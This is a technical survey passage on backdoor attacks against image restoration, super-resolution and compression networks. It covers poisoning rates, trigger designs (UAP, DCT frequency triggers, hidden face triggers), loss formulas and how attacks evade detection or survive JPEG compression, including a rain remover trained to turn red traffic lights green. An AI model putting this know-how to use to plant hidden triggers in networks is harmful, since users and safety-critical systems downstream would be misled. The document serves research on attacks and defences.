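# Backdoor attacks on image restoration and other image-to-image networks, and how well they stay hidden

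## What restoration networks do and what a backdoor in one is

An image-to-image network is a neural network whose input and output are both images. Denoisers remove grain from photographs, super-resolution (SR) networks make small pictures larger and sharper, and others compress, colour or edit images. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a network and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network does its ordinary job. Researchers first showed backdoors in 2017, in networks that classify images. There is much less work on backdoors in networks that output images, and most of it dates from 2023 or later. Whether anyone would notice such a backdoor depends largely on how developers train and test these networks.

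### Training on pairs

Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei (2016), in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, treat denoising, super-resolution and colorization as one kind of problem, where the input is a degraded image and the output is a good one. Training a network for this takes many pairs of a degraded input and its correct output, which is called the training target. Attack papers often call the target the label, a term from classification.

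Developers mostly make these pairs themselves, by starting from a sharp picture and spoiling it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Empowered Super-Resolution*, a survey of the field, write the spoiling as a formula, which in words is

low-resolution input = (blurred high-resolution picture, shrunk by a factor s) + noise

*FADPNet* (2025) trains a network to enlarge faces. It shrinks 18,000 face photographs from 128 × 128 pixels to 16 × 16 by bicubic interpolation, a standard resizing method, and the network learns to reconstruct the originals from the small versions. *FiDeSR* (2026) uses the same approach with a more elaborate set of simulated degradations.

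Training adjusts the network's weights θ so as to make this sum small:

Σᵢ E( F(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here xᵢ is a degraded input, yᵢ is its training target, F is the network, and E is the loss, which measures the distance between two pictures. A pixel loss averages the absolute differences (L1) or the squared differences (L2) over all pixels and colour channels. *FADPNet* uses only L1.

Many different sharp patches shrink to the same small patch, so the input does not determine the correct output. A pixel loss then favors something like a blend of the candidates, because that has the lowest expected pixel error. The survey by Zhang and colleagues attributes the overly smooth look of many SR results to this. Another weakness, which Johnson and colleagues point out, is that shifting a picture by one pixel produces a large pixel error even though the picture looks the same to a person. They instead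 used a perceptual loss, which runs the output and the target through a second network, already trained to classify images, and compares the internal activations. Current systems often combine the two kinds of loss. *FiDeSR*, for example, gives its squared pixel error a weight of 1 and its perceptual term a weight of 2.

The sum above does not require yᵢ to be a sharp version of xᵢ. Training moves the output towards whatever image is used as the target, which makes a backdoor possible.

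Restored pictures go to software as well as to human viewers. Noise and low resolution remove detail that recognition software needs, so an engineer may put a denoiser or an SR network in front of a classifier, which names what a picture shows, or a detector, which draws boxes around objects. A model that receives the restored picture is called a downstream model. *I2I Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) states as background that denoising often precedes image classification, but does not measure how common this is. The claim is plausible for surveillance video and medical images, two of the uses that the SR survey lists, although a person may well be viewing the results in those cases.

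### PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

Papers on restoration, and papers on attacking it, rely on three numbers. All three need the correct picture for comparison.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the mean squared pixel error, MSE, put on a logarithmic scale in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀( MAX² / MSE )

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, 255 for an ordinary 8-bit image. A higher PSNR means the two images are closer. At 30 dB, MAX²/MSE is 1,000, so MSE is 65,025/1,000, or about 65. Its square root is about 8, so a typical pixel is off by about 8 grey levels out of 255. The typical error is about 2.6 levels at 40 dB and about 25 at 20 dB. Each 6 dB increase in PSNR roughly halves this error.

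PSNR is based on the average squared error over the whole picture, so it doesn't show where the error is. A 128 × 128 pixel picture might be perfect except for one 16 × 16 square in which every pixel is off by 64 levels. The square is 1/64 of the area, so MSE is 64²/64 = 64 and PSNR is about 30 dB, the same as if every pixel in the picture were off by 8 levels. PSNR may therefore not distinguish an obvious local error from a faint, even one when someone uses it to look for tampering.

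The structural similarity index (SSIM) works on small windows, typically 8 × 8 or 11 × 11 pixels. For two windows a and b with mean brightness μ, variance σ² and covariance σab it is

SSIM(a, b) = (2·μa·μb + c1)(2·σab + c2) / [ (μa² + μb² + c1)(σa² + σb² + c2) ]

where c1 and c2 are small constants that keep the fraction stable. The first factor concerns brightness, the second contrast and structure. Two identical windows give 1, and the score for a picture is the average over its windows.

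Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) applies the idea behind perceptual losses to measurement. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, pass both pictures through a trained network, normalise the activations at each position in each layer, weight the channels, and take the squared difference:

LPIPS(a, b) = Σ over layers l of the mean over positions of ‖ wₗ ⊙ (âₗ − b̂ₗ) ‖²

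Here âₗ and b̂ₗ are the normalised activations in layer l, wₗ holds the channel weights, and ⊙ multiplies channel by channel. A lower distance means the images are more alike. To test whether such distances match human judgement, they showed people an original patch of 64 × 64 pixels and two distorted versions, and asked which version was closer to the original. Guessing would score 50%, and people agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Squared error matched people's choices 63.2% of the time and SSIM 63.1%, while distances from three standard classification networks matched them 67.0% to 68.9% of the time before any tuning on human judgements. Blur accounts for part of the gap, because it changes how a picture looks a lot but adds little pixel error.

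LPIPS is better than the older measures by a few points on a scale that tops out near 74, but it is no substitute for human judgment. *GigaBench* (2026) reports that, on very large images, LPIPS ranked the families of SR methods in the same order as PSNR did and did not match the human judges' ranking. A low LPIPS between a marked picture and its original is evidence that the mark is faint, but does not establish that a person would miss it.

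### Backdoors in classifiers

The idea of a backdoor in a neural network goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Training could take weeks on many processors, so users handed the work to a cloud provider or downloaded a finished model and adapted it. Gu and colleagues investigated whether a stranger who sets the weights in this way could supply a network that passes the user's own tests but fails when the attacker chooses.

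They began with handwritten digits and an ordinary network with 99.5% accuracy. To a random share of the training images they added marked copies, with a single bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner, and gave each copy a false label. Then they retrained the network on everything together. The share of altered examples in the training set is the poisoning rate; Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, define it as

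poisoning rate = poisoned samples / (poisoned samples + benign samples)

A poisoning rate of 10% was enough for the digits. Gu and colleagues used the single pixel as the trigger and tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. The error on unmarked digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over the clean network and in some cases fell. On marked digits, the network failed to output the attacker's chosen label at most 0.09% of the time. Users normally test with ordinary images, which don't contain the trigger, so their tests don't reveal the backdoor and give them no reason to reject the network.

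The second experiment used photographs of American traffic signs and three triggers about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The backdoored networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. This percentage is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that produce the misbehaviour the attacker wants. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

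Average accuracy on clean traffic-sign images was 90.0% for the honest network and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the three backdoored ones, which Gu and colleagues call comparable. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, describe the BadNets result as leaving benign accuracy "essentially unchanged". That is fair for the digits, but in the bomb network, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. The average hides most of that drop, but a tester who broke the results down by type of sign would have seen it.

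Retraining did not remove the backdoor either. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs, as someone who had downloaded it might do. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly higher than a network without a backdoor that was retrained the same way. When the trigger was present, the backdoored network scored 61.6%, while the other scored 70.2% on the same images.

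### When the output is a picture

Jiang and colleagues write the attacker's two goals for a restoration network F as a pair of equations:

F(clean input) = normal output

F(triggered input) = backdoor target image

The normal output is the denoised or enlarged picture. The backdoor target image is the one the attacker wants the network to produce instead, and it may be unrelated to the input. The attacker can also choose a less ambitious goal, such as a noisy or blurred result.

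Both equations are ideals. Even a clean SR network does not reproduce the correct picture exactly, so a fair test of the first goal compares the backdoored network with a clean baseline, meaning the same architecture trained without the attack. If the baseline scores 30 dB on a test set, the backdoored network has to match that score.

A backdoor in an image-to-image network has to control a whole picture rather than a single class label. In a digit classifier with ten possible answers, the attack succeeds once the false one scores highest. A colour picture of 128 × 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers, and the attacker needs nearly all of them to be right while the same weights go on restoring ordinary photographs. Jiang and colleagues found this mapping much harder to train, and triggers borrowed from attacks on classifiers often reduced the network's normal quality somewhat.

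A tampered training target is also easier to spot in a restoration dataset than in a classification dataset. Guo and colleagues note that a defender who looks through a classifier's training data can easily spot mislabelled samples. In a restoration dataset, the defender can compare each target image directly with its input. If the inputs were made by shrinking the targets, a defender who knows how can shrink a target again and check whether it matches. An attacker who wants an output very different from the correct restoration must get a similarly wrong target past such a check, or control the training so that nobody performs one.

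A backdoor attack on a restoration network can partly succeed. A classifier either labels a stop sign as a speed limit or it doesn't, but a restored picture may show the attacker's image faintly, in one corner, or with the original scene still visible through it. Jiang and colleagues therefore report two SSIM scores, one comparing the output for a clean input with the correct picture, and the other comparing the output for a triggered input with the backdoor target image. Calculating a success rate requires choosing a threshold, and the rate depends on that choice.

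### Who the attacker is, and where the attack could show

Some attackers alter only the training data. They put altered pictures or ready-made pairs of inputs and targets on the internet and wait for a developer to collect them. Guo and colleagues call this partial control. The developer still chooses the architecture, the loss and the training schedule, and can inspect the data before using it. An attacker who supplies finished pairs controls both the input and the target. If the developer instead downloads only sharp pictures and degrades them to make the inputs, the attacker controls the target directly but can influence the input only through the degradation step, which may well damage a delicate trigger.

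Other attackers train the network themselves and publish it. Jiang and colleagues assume a malicious provider of this kind, as does BadNets. The provider can alter the loss function as well as the data, and doesn't have to show anyone the training set. The user receives a file of weights and can only run or examine it.

A third kind of attacker cares about the downstream model and uses the restored picture as a means. For a classifier C that is itself honest, the goals become

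C( F(clean input) ) = C( normal output )

C( F(triggered input) ) ≠ C( normal output )

The restored picture may look good to a person as long as the classifier misclassifies it. An attacker can pursue this aim through either the data or the published model. Success is again yes or no, depending on whether the classifier's predicted class changes.

An attack on a restoration network can show up in the training data, as odd inputs or targets, or in the network's results on clean images, if these are worse than a clean baseline model's. Someone may also notice the triggered input or its output. Who can check each of these varies. A person who downloads a finished model never sees the training data. A developer who trains on collected data sees all of it, but may not see the images that users submit later. The output for a triggered input is conspicuous if it is an unrelated image on someone's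 screen, but may go unnoticed if it is fed straight into a detector.

The word "stealthy" in an attack paper can refer to any of these places. Jiang and colleagues use LPIPS to measure how faint the trigger is in the input, which doesn't show how strange the output looks. Testing a claim of stealth therefore requires knowing which place it refers to. A defence that works at one of these places in a classifier may also not work in a network that outputs images.

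### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which were discovered earlier. An adversarial example is an ordinary input with a small change, often invisible, that makes an unaltered network fail. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in a non-malicious program, whereas a backdoor is put there by an attacker. To make an adversarial example, the attacker must search for a change that happens to work on the network as it is, but with a backdoor he can choose the trigger and then train the network to respond to it.

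Restoration networks are vulnerable to both adversarial attacks and backdoors. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier adversarial attacks on denoising, deblurring, colorization and super-resolution networks, which mostly aim to degrade the output. One kind of adversarial attack, the universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), is similar to a backdoor trigger because it uses a single faint pattern, found by optimisation, to change a network's output on many different images. An attacker can first find a UAP and then turn it into a backdoor trigger by training the network to respond to it more strongly.

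Comparing a backdoored network with a clean one helps separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of the trigger pattern itself. In one of the traffic-sign experiments, where a yellow square sticker was meant to cause any wrong answer, the sticker lowered the clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. The backdoored network's accuracy fell to 1.3% on the same images. The sticker itself explains the 8-point drop, and the backdoor explains the rest. The equivalent test for a restoration network is to run the triggered image through both models and compare the outputs. If the clean model also returns the attacker's image, the pattern can produce that output without backdoor training.

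## Early attacks and watermarks, 2019 to early 2024

In 2019, researchers trained hidden behaviour into image-to-image networks. They called it a Trojan, a by-product or a watermark, so their work is easy to miss when searching for backdoors. *I2I Backdoor*, a 2024 paper by Jiang and colleagues, describes its attack as the first backdoor attack on such networks.

### A rain remover that changes traffic lights

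Raindrops on a camera lens interfere with software that detects cars and signs, so engineers may first use a neural network to remove the drops from each picture. In *Trojan Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*, Ding, Tian and colleagues (2019) trained one such network, DeRaindrop Net, to turn red traffic lights green while removing the raindrops.

The attack altered 6.25% of the training pairs for a rain-removal network. Each altered pair had five red lights pasted at random places in the rainy input and five green lights at the same places in the dry target. The network learns from these pairs to turn red lights green as well as remove rain. This version has no trigger, so any red light may come out green, and anyone who tests the network on a street scene with a red light might see it happen.

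Ding and colleagues' second version adds a trigger, a cartoon pattern. In half of the altered pairs, the input shows a red light with the cartoon, and the target shows a green light with the cartoon. In the other half, the cartoon is absent and the light is red in both images, which makes the colour change depend on the cartoon. They also trained RCAN, a super-resolution network, to change a traffic sign when a trigger is present, with 20% of the pairs altered. Both networks fit the definition of a backdoor, so a backdoored super-resolution network existed in 2019.

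The evidence that the attack works is weaker than it is for classifiers. Ding and colleagues measured the PSNR of the object in the input and in the output against the attacker's object, then divided the increase by the output's PSNR. The result was 44% for the triggered traffic light and 17% for RCAN's triggered sign. The smaller gain may not mean the attack failed, since two speed-limit signs already look much alike, but it also doesn't show that a detector would read the false sign. Ding and colleagues give example pictures but don't report how often a light changed colour, with or without the cartoon.

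On ordinary rainy pictures, the backdoored version of DeRaindrop Net lost 1.56% of its PSNR compared with a clean model, or about half a decibel for a network that scores 30 dB. RCAN lost 0.18%. Someone with a clean model for comparison might notice the drop in DeRaindrop Net, but probably nobody would notice the drop in RCAN.

A pasted object, such as a traffic light floating in a hedge, can look odd in a training picture. To hide these objects, Ding and colleagues used a second network to predict which parts of a picture attract the eye, and pasted objects only where its score was low. The attacked network still learned to change traffic lights when 10% of the training pictures each contained one hidden light. The experiment did not test whether people looking through the data would miss the lights. This placement method also gives no protection against a defender who shrinks each super-resolution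 target and compares it with its input.

Many developers train on small crops instead of whole pictures, which makes the attack harder because the network can learn to link the trigger to the traffic light only if both fall in the same crop. Ding and colleagues chose smaller training pictures for the cartoon experiment for this reason. They also propose cropping as a defence, but report that they could still plant hidden behaviour in some models.

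### Watermarks with a secret input

A company that publishes a trained denoiser may want to prove later that someone else's product is a copy. Quan, Teng and colleagues (2020), in *Watermarking Deep Neural Networks in Image Processing*, proposed a method for denoisers and SR networks that works in the same way as a backdoor. The owner makes a secret picture K by drawing every pixel at random between 0 and 1, which looks like static on an old television. The owner also makes an answer picture S, and then retrains the network, changing its weights from θ₀ to θ*, so that

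F(K; θ*) = S

while the quality of F(x; θ*) stays about the same as that of F(x; θ₀) on ordinary pictures x.

The owner checks a suspicious network by feeding it K and comparing the output with the expected answer. This takes only one query and doesn't require access to the weights.

Quan and colleagues had two reasons to expect little damage to normal results. Pure static is far from any photograph, so changing what the network does with static should hardly affect what it does with photographs. The answer picture also fits the network's task, since for a denoiser it is a simply smoothed version of K, and for an SR network it is K enlarged by interpolation with sharpened edges. The answer is recognisable because a good denoiser would not normally produce such a crude result. Quan and colleagues report no noticeable loss of quality and say the watermark survives fine-tuning and compression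 of the network.

The owner's purpose differs from an attacker's, and so does the trigger, which is a whole secret image that can't be added to other photographs. Still, the watermark shows that a denoiser can learn a second behaviour that its ordinary results don't reveal, even though Quan and colleagues thought image-processing networks had less spare capacity than classifiers.

*Model Watermarking for Image Processing Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) puts the same invisible mark into every picture that the network outputs, without using a secret input. If a thief trains a copy on these outputs, the copy learns to produce the mark too. *Deep Model Intellectual Property Protection via Deep Watermarking* (2021) trains the network and the marking jointly. The copy's ability to learn the mark matters for attacks because it shows that a network can pick up a pattern from its training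 targets that people cannot see.

### A compressor as its own teacher

*BAAAN* (2020) extended backdoors to autoencoders, which squeeze an input into a short code and rebuild it from the code, and to networks that generate pictures from scratch. A learned image compressor is an autoencoder too. Its encoder turns a picture x into a list of numbers, the system rounds these and packs them into a file, and the decoder rebuilds a picture x̂ from the file. Training minimises

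rate + λ · distortion

where rate is the estimated size of the file in bits, distortion is the squared difference between x and x̂, and λ sets how much quality counts against size.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression via Adaptive Frequency Trigger*, attacked two compressors of this kind, AE-Hyperprior and Cheng-Anchor. They ruled out ordinary data poisoning because a compressor's training uses each picture as both input and target. If an attacker slips a marked picture into the training set, the compressor merely learns to reproduce the mark.

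The attacker therefore changes the weights by retraining a finished compressor's encoder on public images, then passes the altered encoder on to users. This doesn't require the original training data, and the decoder stays unchanged. The encoder and decoder often run on different machines, such as a server and a phone, so the attacker needs to reach only one of them. The person who opens a file usually has only the decoder.

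### Adding a trigger by frequency

The trigger in this attack is a faint change to the picture's frequencies. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG also uses, rewrites a small square patch of pixels as a sum of wave patterns. For a patch p of n × n pixels, the strength of the pattern with frequency u in one direction and v in the other is, up to a constant,

c(u, v) = Σᵢ Σⱼ p(i, j) · cos[ π(2i + 1)u / 2n ] · cos[ π(2j + 1)v / 2n ]

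Low values of u and v describe broad shading, and high values describe fine detail. If an attacker changes one of these strengths and transforms back, a weak ripple spreads over the whole patch, changing each pixel only slightly.

A small network makes the trigger. It cuts the image into patches, applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each one, adds a trigger t, and transforms the result back. The trigger is a product, t = g ⊙ w, where g selects 16 of the 64 frequencies, from the middle of the range, and w sets how strongly to change them in each patch. Because it works patch by patch, the method can handle images of any size, which some earlier frequency triggers could not.

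Yu and colleagues train the trigger network and the encoder together, so that each adapts to the other. One of their goals is to make the file as large as possible. For a marked picture T(x), the loss is

rate(x) + λ · max[ distortion(x), distortion(T(x)) ] − β · rate(T(x))

The minus sign rewards a large file for the marked picture. The maximum makes training focus on whichever of the two pictures the compressor currently rebuilds worse, so both stay sharp. Another term keeps the mean squared difference between x and T(x) near 0.005², with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. This corresponds to a typical change of 1.3 grey levels out of 255, or a PSNR of 46 dB between the marked and unmarked pictures. When the goal is instead to ruin the rebuilt picture, the loss rewards a low PSNR for that picture and holds the file size down.

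Yu and colleagues trained one Cheng-Anchor encoder to respond to four triggers at once. On 24 standard test photographs, it gave these averages:

| Model and input | PSNR of the rebuilt picture | Bits per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, ordinary picture | 31.08 dB | 0.275 |
| Backdoored model, ordinary picture | 30.85 dB | 0.260 |
| Backdoored model, file-size trigger | 31.09 dB | 9.053 |
| Backdoored model, quality trigger | 5.02 dB | 0.224 |

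The test photographs measure 768 × 512 pixels, so the file-size trigger turns a file of about 13 kilobytes into one of about 445. A person looking at the picture sees nothing wrong, but a program that records file sizes would catch the change immediately. The quality trigger leaves the file small but visibly ruins the picture, with a typical pixel off by more than 140 grey levels.

On ordinary pictures, the backdoored model's PSNR is 0.23 dB lower, but its files are 5% smaller. Compressing files further usually lowers quality, so the backdoor accounts for only part of that drop. A tester with a clean copy of the model could measure the difference but would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

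The other two triggers target a downstream model that labels every pixel of a street scene. One makes it label cars as road and succeeded on 78.2% of the relevant pixels. The other makes it label vegetation as buildings and succeeded on 95.3%. In a separate experiment with only the car trigger and a labelling network whose backbone differed from the one used in training, the success rate averaged 71.5% over six quality settings. The rebuilt pictures with and without the trigger differed by about 2 grey levels. A person would notice nothing in the input or the output, and the attack did not target the file size. However, the attacker adds the trigger only where there are cars, so he first has to find them by running a labelling network on the picture. That is easy with stored pictures and harder with a live camera.

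Yu and colleagues present a similar trigger for faces as a way to protect privacy, because it stops a face recogniser from matching the rebuilt photograph to the person. The recogniser's accuracy fell from over 90% to an average of 28.3%, ranging from 3% at the lowest quality setting to 56% at the highest, so the trigger worked better when the compressor discarded more data.

### Blur, JPEG and unfamiliar downstream models

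A trigger this faint is easy to damage. In the 2023 experiments, AE-Hyperprior rebuilt a picture with the quality trigger at 3.46 dB. Slightly blurring the picture before compression raised this to 20.76 dB, while the same blur lowered the result for ordinary pictures by only about 2 dB. Making the trigger three times as strong brought the result back down to 4.08 dB, but it also reduced the marked picture's similarity to the original from 46 dB to around 36 dB.

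Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression*, an extended version from December of that year, tried to avoid this cost. They measured how much each frequency suffers from blur, noise and JPEG compression, and put the trigger in those that suffer least. They also added a second stage of training, in which only the encoder learns, from marked pictures that they had already blurred, made noisy or saved as JPEGs. For the file-size attack on AE-Hyperprior, averaged over all quality settings, the results in bits per pixel were:

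| Treatment before compression | 2023 trigger | 2024 trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.21 | 6.07 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 0.5 | 3.12 | 5.51 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.08 | 4.20 | 6.42 |
| JPEG at quality 50 | 0.80 | 2.53 |

Saving a picture as a JPEG is easy and common, and it almost completely disabled the 2023 trigger. A simple blended pattern in the comparison, which hardly worked even on untreated images, gave 0.74. The new trigger loses more than half of its effect to JPEG but still triples the file size. In some of the JPEG tests, a plain white square in the corner did better than either because it is a much larger change, with a PSNR of about 23 dB, so an attacker has to choose between making a trigger hard to see and making it hard to remove.

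The same tables show that the frequency trigger is better, but that an attacker could do much of the same damage without the DCT. LIRA, an older method from attacks on classifiers, also uses a network to make the trigger but works directly on the pixels. At the same strength, LIRA reached 5.91 bits per pixel on AE-Hyperprior, almost as much as the 2023 frequency trigger. The gap was wider for the quality attack, where LIRA reduced the picture to 10.74 dB on average and the frequency trigger to 5.64 dB.

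The second change concerns downstream models that the attacker has never seen. A trigger trained against one labelling network may push a car's pixels only just across the border into "road", and another network draws that border elsewhere. The 2024 version therefore trains on mixtures of the attacked and the unattacked result, so that even a diluted attack has to succeed, and it penalises near misses such as "building". The share of car pixels that came out as road changed as follows:

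| Labelling network and street scenes | 2023 attack | 2024 attack |
|---|---|---|
| The network used in training, same dataset | 94.6% | 99.0% |
| PSPNet, same dataset | 27.7% | 55.0% |
| DeepLabV3+ with a new backbone, KITTI dataset | 17.7% | 44.4% |
| DeepLabV3+ with a new backbone, CamVid dataset | 22.4% | 41.7% |

The improvement is large, but the attack still fails on about half of the pixels when the network or dataset is unfamiliar. The 2023 figure of 71.5% came from a network closely related to the one used in training, so it overstates how well the attack would work for someone who has to guess the downstream model.

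Yu and colleagues also tried altering the decoder instead of the encoder. This can't enlarge the file, because the file is created before the decoder runs. It also lowered the car trigger's success rate from 94.6% to 61.2%. They think the clean encoder weakens the trigger before it reaches the decoder.

### AS-FIBA: a face that stays blurred

In *AS-FIBA* (March 2024), Song, Gao and colleagues attacked networks that restore old or poor photographs of faces. They argue that a fixed output picture unrelated to the input would give the attack away and encourage people to build defences, so their backdoor target is a worse copy of the input. They shrink the input photograph I to a tenth of its width and height, enlarge it again, and call the result I₀.₁. Each block of 10 × 10 pixels then holds about as much information as one pixel did.

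The restoration network F trains on the sum

0.75 · ‖F(I) − sharp face‖ + 0.125 · ‖F(Iₚ) − I₀.₁‖ + 0.125 · ‖F(I′ₚ) − sharp face‖

The first term is the ordinary training loss. In the second, Iₚ is the photograph with the trigger, and the network learns to return the blurred copy. In the third, I′ₚ is the photograph with a false trigger, and the network learns to restore it. Without this term, the network might learn not to restore any photograph that looks slightly tampered with.

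The trigger comes from an ordinary picture that the attacker picks. A separate network hides this picture in the face photograph. It splits the features of both pictures into high and low frequencies, and for each band computes

mixed features = trigger features ⊗ S(face features) + face features

S uses the face's features to compute a weight for each channel, so how much of the trigger picture's shading and fine detail is added depends on the face. Song and colleagues train the hiding network to make the marked photograph look like the unmarked one, and to let a decoder recover the trigger picture from the difference between them. They don't need access to the restoration network to do this, and they can reuse the hiding network with any trigger picture.

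In practice, the selection favors low frequencies. The mean squared error between marked and unmarked photographs was 35.5 in the low frequencies and 0.59 in the high ones. For FIBA, the earlier attack on which the method builds, the errors were 312.2 and 0.55. The new trigger is thus much fainter than FIBA's, but it mostly uses the same band.

The abstract goes further, and calls the trigger less perceptible than those of FIBA, WaNet and ISSBA. WaNet warps a picture slightly, and ISSBA hides a different pattern in each picture. The numbers do not bear this out for ISSBA:

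| Trigger | PSNR of the input | LPIPS of the input | Attack success | Clean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.21 dB | 0.674 | | |
| WaNet | 20.94 dB | 0.640 | 56.9% | 97.6% |
| ISSBA | 22.19 dB | 0.666 | 81.8% | 98.9% |
| FIBA | 21.09 dB | 0.684 | 77.9% | 99.2% |
| AS-FIBA | 21.99 dB | 0.675 | 81.7% | 95.7% |

ISSBA has the better PSNR and LPIPS, and its attack succeeds just as often. The two quality columns are also a weak test of visibility, because they compare each marked photograph with the sharp original, not with its unmarked version. For example, WaNet's warped inputs have a better LPIPS than inputs with no trigger.

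The last two columns are averages over six restoration networks and three sets of real photographs. These photographs have no sharp originals, so Song and colleagues use LPIPS to measure whether an output is closer to the clean model's restoration or to the blurred copy I₀.₁. An attack succeeds if the output for a marked photograph is closer to the blurred copy, and clean success means that the output for an unmarked photograph is closer to the restoration. This is a lenient test of clean quality, because an output can be visibly worse than the clean model's and still be closer to it than to a heavily blurred copy.

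AS-FIBA has the lowest clean success of the four, mostly because of one network, CodeFormer. Clean success on CodeFormer was between 79.6% and 83.3%, so about one ordinary face in five came out closer to the blurred copy. A developer who ran a few dozen photographs through it would see that something was wrong. GFP-GAN scored almost 100% on both measures. The attack mostly failed on GPEN, where it succeeded on 56%, 16% and 0.1% of the photographs in the three sets.

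Song and colleagues also report NIQE, which scores how natural a picture looks without a reference image (lower is better). For the network HiFaceGAN, ordinary results on one set worsened from 3.45 to 4.10, although a separate face-quality score improved. The comparison is doubtful for other networks because the table lists identical scores, to two decimals on all three sets, for the clean versions of CodeFormer and GFP-GAN, and likewise for those of VQFR and RestoreFormer. This looks like a copying error, and it leaves the true clean baseline uncertain for at least two of the six networks.

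### Whether a poor result looks like an attack

If a backdoored restoration network returns a blurred face, the user will probably blame the photograph, because restoration networks do fail on hard photographs. A stranger's portrait or a company logo couldn't be explained that way. The degraded target also differs from one input to the next, which helps against STRIP, a defence that mixes other pictures into an input and checks whether the output stays suspiciously constant. In a test on HiFaceGAN, AS-FIBA's outputs varied about as much as clean ones.

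The degradation is noticeable, however, although Song and colleagues describe the outputs as "slightly more degraded". On one set of photographs, GFP-GAN's outputs for triggered inputs had an average NIQE of 12.26 (higher is worse), compared with 9.17 for the low-quality input photographs. By this measure, the network made the pictures worse. A user comparing the two versions side by side would notice this, and running the same photograph through a clean model would show that the photograph was not the cause. Song and colleagues did not ask people what they noticed or suspected, so the case for the degraded target is plausible but untested.

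A poor result is probably harder to recognise as an attack than an unrelated picture, but it is easier to notice than the normal-looking output of the compression attack that hides cars. It also gains the attacker less, because anyone who can add a trigger to a photograph could ruin the photograph instead. The backdoor is useful only if someone else looks at the input or keeps a copy of it, and the attacker needs it to seem untouched.

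## One trigger, one fixed output picture: the I2I backdoor, 2024

The I2I backdoor, which Jiang and colleagues published in July 2024, makes a network discard its input and return one fixed image when the trigger is present. In these experiments, the image is a picture of a bug. AS-FIBA was meant to avoid this kind of output, which anyone looking at the screen would notice. The I2I attack can therefore be stealthy only before it is activated, which requires a faint trigger and a network that restores ordinary pictures as well as a clean network does.

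The attacker publishes a finished model, so users never see the training pairs, which might give a picture of a bug as the "correct" restoration of a street scene. Jiang and colleagues made the backdoor output an unrelated picture rather than a degraded one because they consider this harder to achieve and more harmful.

### A pattern that already points at the target

A white square in the corner of a picture means nothing to a denoiser until backdoor training gives it a meaning. Jiang and colleagues wanted a trigger that gives the training a head start, so they compute a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) for the network they are about to attack. With F for the network, x for an ordinary input and B for the backdoor target image, they look for a pattern t that makes

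‖F(x + t) − B‖²

small. The network's weights stay as they are, and only the pixels of t change. The search starts from random values and works through ten ordinary pictures in turn, always adjusting the same t, so that the pattern ends up pushing many different pictures towards the bug. It took between 18 seconds for the fastest of the five networks and 128 seconds for the slowest, on one graphics card.

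A cap on every pixel of t keeps the pattern faint. Jiang and colleagues set the cap at 15 grey levels out of 255 in the journal version and 20 in the preprint. Both versions print the same denoising results, so it is unclear which cap produced them. If every pixel sat at the cap, the PSNR between the marked and unmarked picture would be 24.6 dB for a cap of 15 and 22.1 dB for a cap of 20. The 2023 trigger for image compressors changed a typical pixel by only 1.3 levels, so the UAP can be many times stronger. The grain in a noisy photograph probably hides some of the UAP, but a plain patch in the corner is fainter as measured by LPIPS.

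Jiang and colleagues don't report what a clean network does with triggered pictures, though one of their tables has an empty column for it. That result would show how much the UAP does without any backdoor training. A pattern this weak presumably can't turn a photograph into a bug by itself, but it might spoil the output.

### Two losses, one set of weights

Backdoor training starts from two losses. For an ordinary input x with the correct output y, they are

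L_main = ‖F(x) − y‖²

L_backdoor = ‖F(x + t) − B‖²

and the simplest approach is to minimise their sum. For the other triggers in the experiments, the marked picture takes the place of x + t.

The two losses train the same weights toward conflicting behavior. A good denoiser gives nearly the same output for a picture and for a slightly grainier copy of it, but L_backdoor trains the network to change its whole output in response to one particular small irregularity, the trigger t. A weight change that makes the network more sensitive to t can also make it more sensitive to ordinary grain, which makes clean results worse.

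Jiang and colleagues found that the larger loss tended to dominate the sum, and that training then settled on a poor solution. Fixed weights are the obvious remedy, and they use 0.9 for the main task and 0.1 for the backdoor as a baseline. On DPIR, one of the five networks, they also raised the backdoor's weight in steps from 0.1 to 0.9. Clean quality fell sharply, while the output for triggered pictures hardly got closer to the bug. So the network learns to produce the bug quite easily, even when the backdoor has only a tenth of the total weight, and the difficulty is keeping the network good at denoising.

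They also borrowed three methods that rebalance the tasks during training. Uncertainty weighting learns an estimate of how uncertain each task is and gives the more uncertain one less weight. Dynamic weight averaging compares each loss with its value a step earlier and gives more weight to the task improving more slowly. PCGrad changes the gradients themselves.

### Gradient projection

The gradient of a loss gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight in the network increases. Training takes a small step in the opposite direction. The main task and the backdoor have separate losses, with gradients g_m and g_b. The gradients conflict when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which means a small step directly opposite one gradient raises the other loss.

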